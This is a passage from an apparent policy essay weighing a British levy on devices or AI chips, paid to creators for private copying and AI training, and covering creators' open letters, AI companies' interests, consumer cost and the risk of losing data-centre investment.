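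A country could also openly split the device levy into two parts, one for each argument. It could base the first part on surveys of private copying, pay it to rightsholders at home and abroad, and lower it as copying declined. Parliament would set the second part as a tax for creators affected by AI. In Britain the first part would also require a new copyright exception, since copying a CD to a phone is still illegal there. Buyers would then get the right to make private copies in return for the first part, but nothing in return for the second.

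### Who would support it

Many creators want the right to refuse AI companies the use of their work, which a levy does not give them. In May 2025 more than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney, Kate Bush and Elton John, asked the prime minister not to let AI companies take their work for free. Bloomberg Law's *Elton John, Dua Lipa Urge UK to Rethink AI Copyright Plans* (2025) quotes their fear of losing future income "if we give our work away". In another open letter in September, published in Complete Music Update's *Open letter from UK creators to Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI* (2025), creators accused mainly foreign companies of breaking the law on a huge scale. Creators who think companies are stealing their work may see £120 a year as an attempt to settle the dispute cheaply.

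Legislators could reassure creators by stating in the law that paying the levy does not give anyone permission to train on anything. Clancarty took this approach to the Smart Fund in the Lords, stressing that it would be an "additional" source of income. But AI companies would then pay and get nothing in return. Mistral supports a levy on its own industry because it would get legal protection for training in exchange. Creators would probably support a hardware levy that didn't include this protection, but AI companies would accept one only if it did.

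Most buyers might never notice £13 in the price of a phone unless a politician or newspaper told them about it. Harrington has already described the Smart Fund in a column as "mugging smartphone shoppers". The usual objection that non-users pay would be stronger for AI than it was for tape, because everyone who bought a cassette at least owned something to record on, while a phone owner may not want to generate anything. A chip levy would be much less visible to consumers, who would pay for it, if at all, through slightly higher software prices.

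Chip makers can sell worldwide, so they could probably pass most of the cost of a levy on to British data centres. They would still object, since other countries might copy it. The largest cloud companies would have more reason to fight it, and both groups are mainly American. A levy on American chips as they enter Britain could provoke the pressure from Washington that the Tony Blair Institute feared from a levy on AI vendors, even if the law did not mention AI companies.

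Governments that compete for data centres would be reluctant to tax the chips inside them. Britain has made investment in computing capacity part of its plan for AI, and if a levy drove away even a few projects, the country could lose more in tax revenue and jobs than creators would gain. If the European Union and Britain adopted the same rate together, companies would find it harder to avoid the levy by moving to a neighbouring country, but governments that still disagree about levies on laptops would have to agree on the rate. The consumer charge is easier for one country to adopt alone. British ministers have asked for evidence on private copying before they consider such a charge, and the cheapest way to get that evidence would be a survey like the ones France and Finland already carry out.
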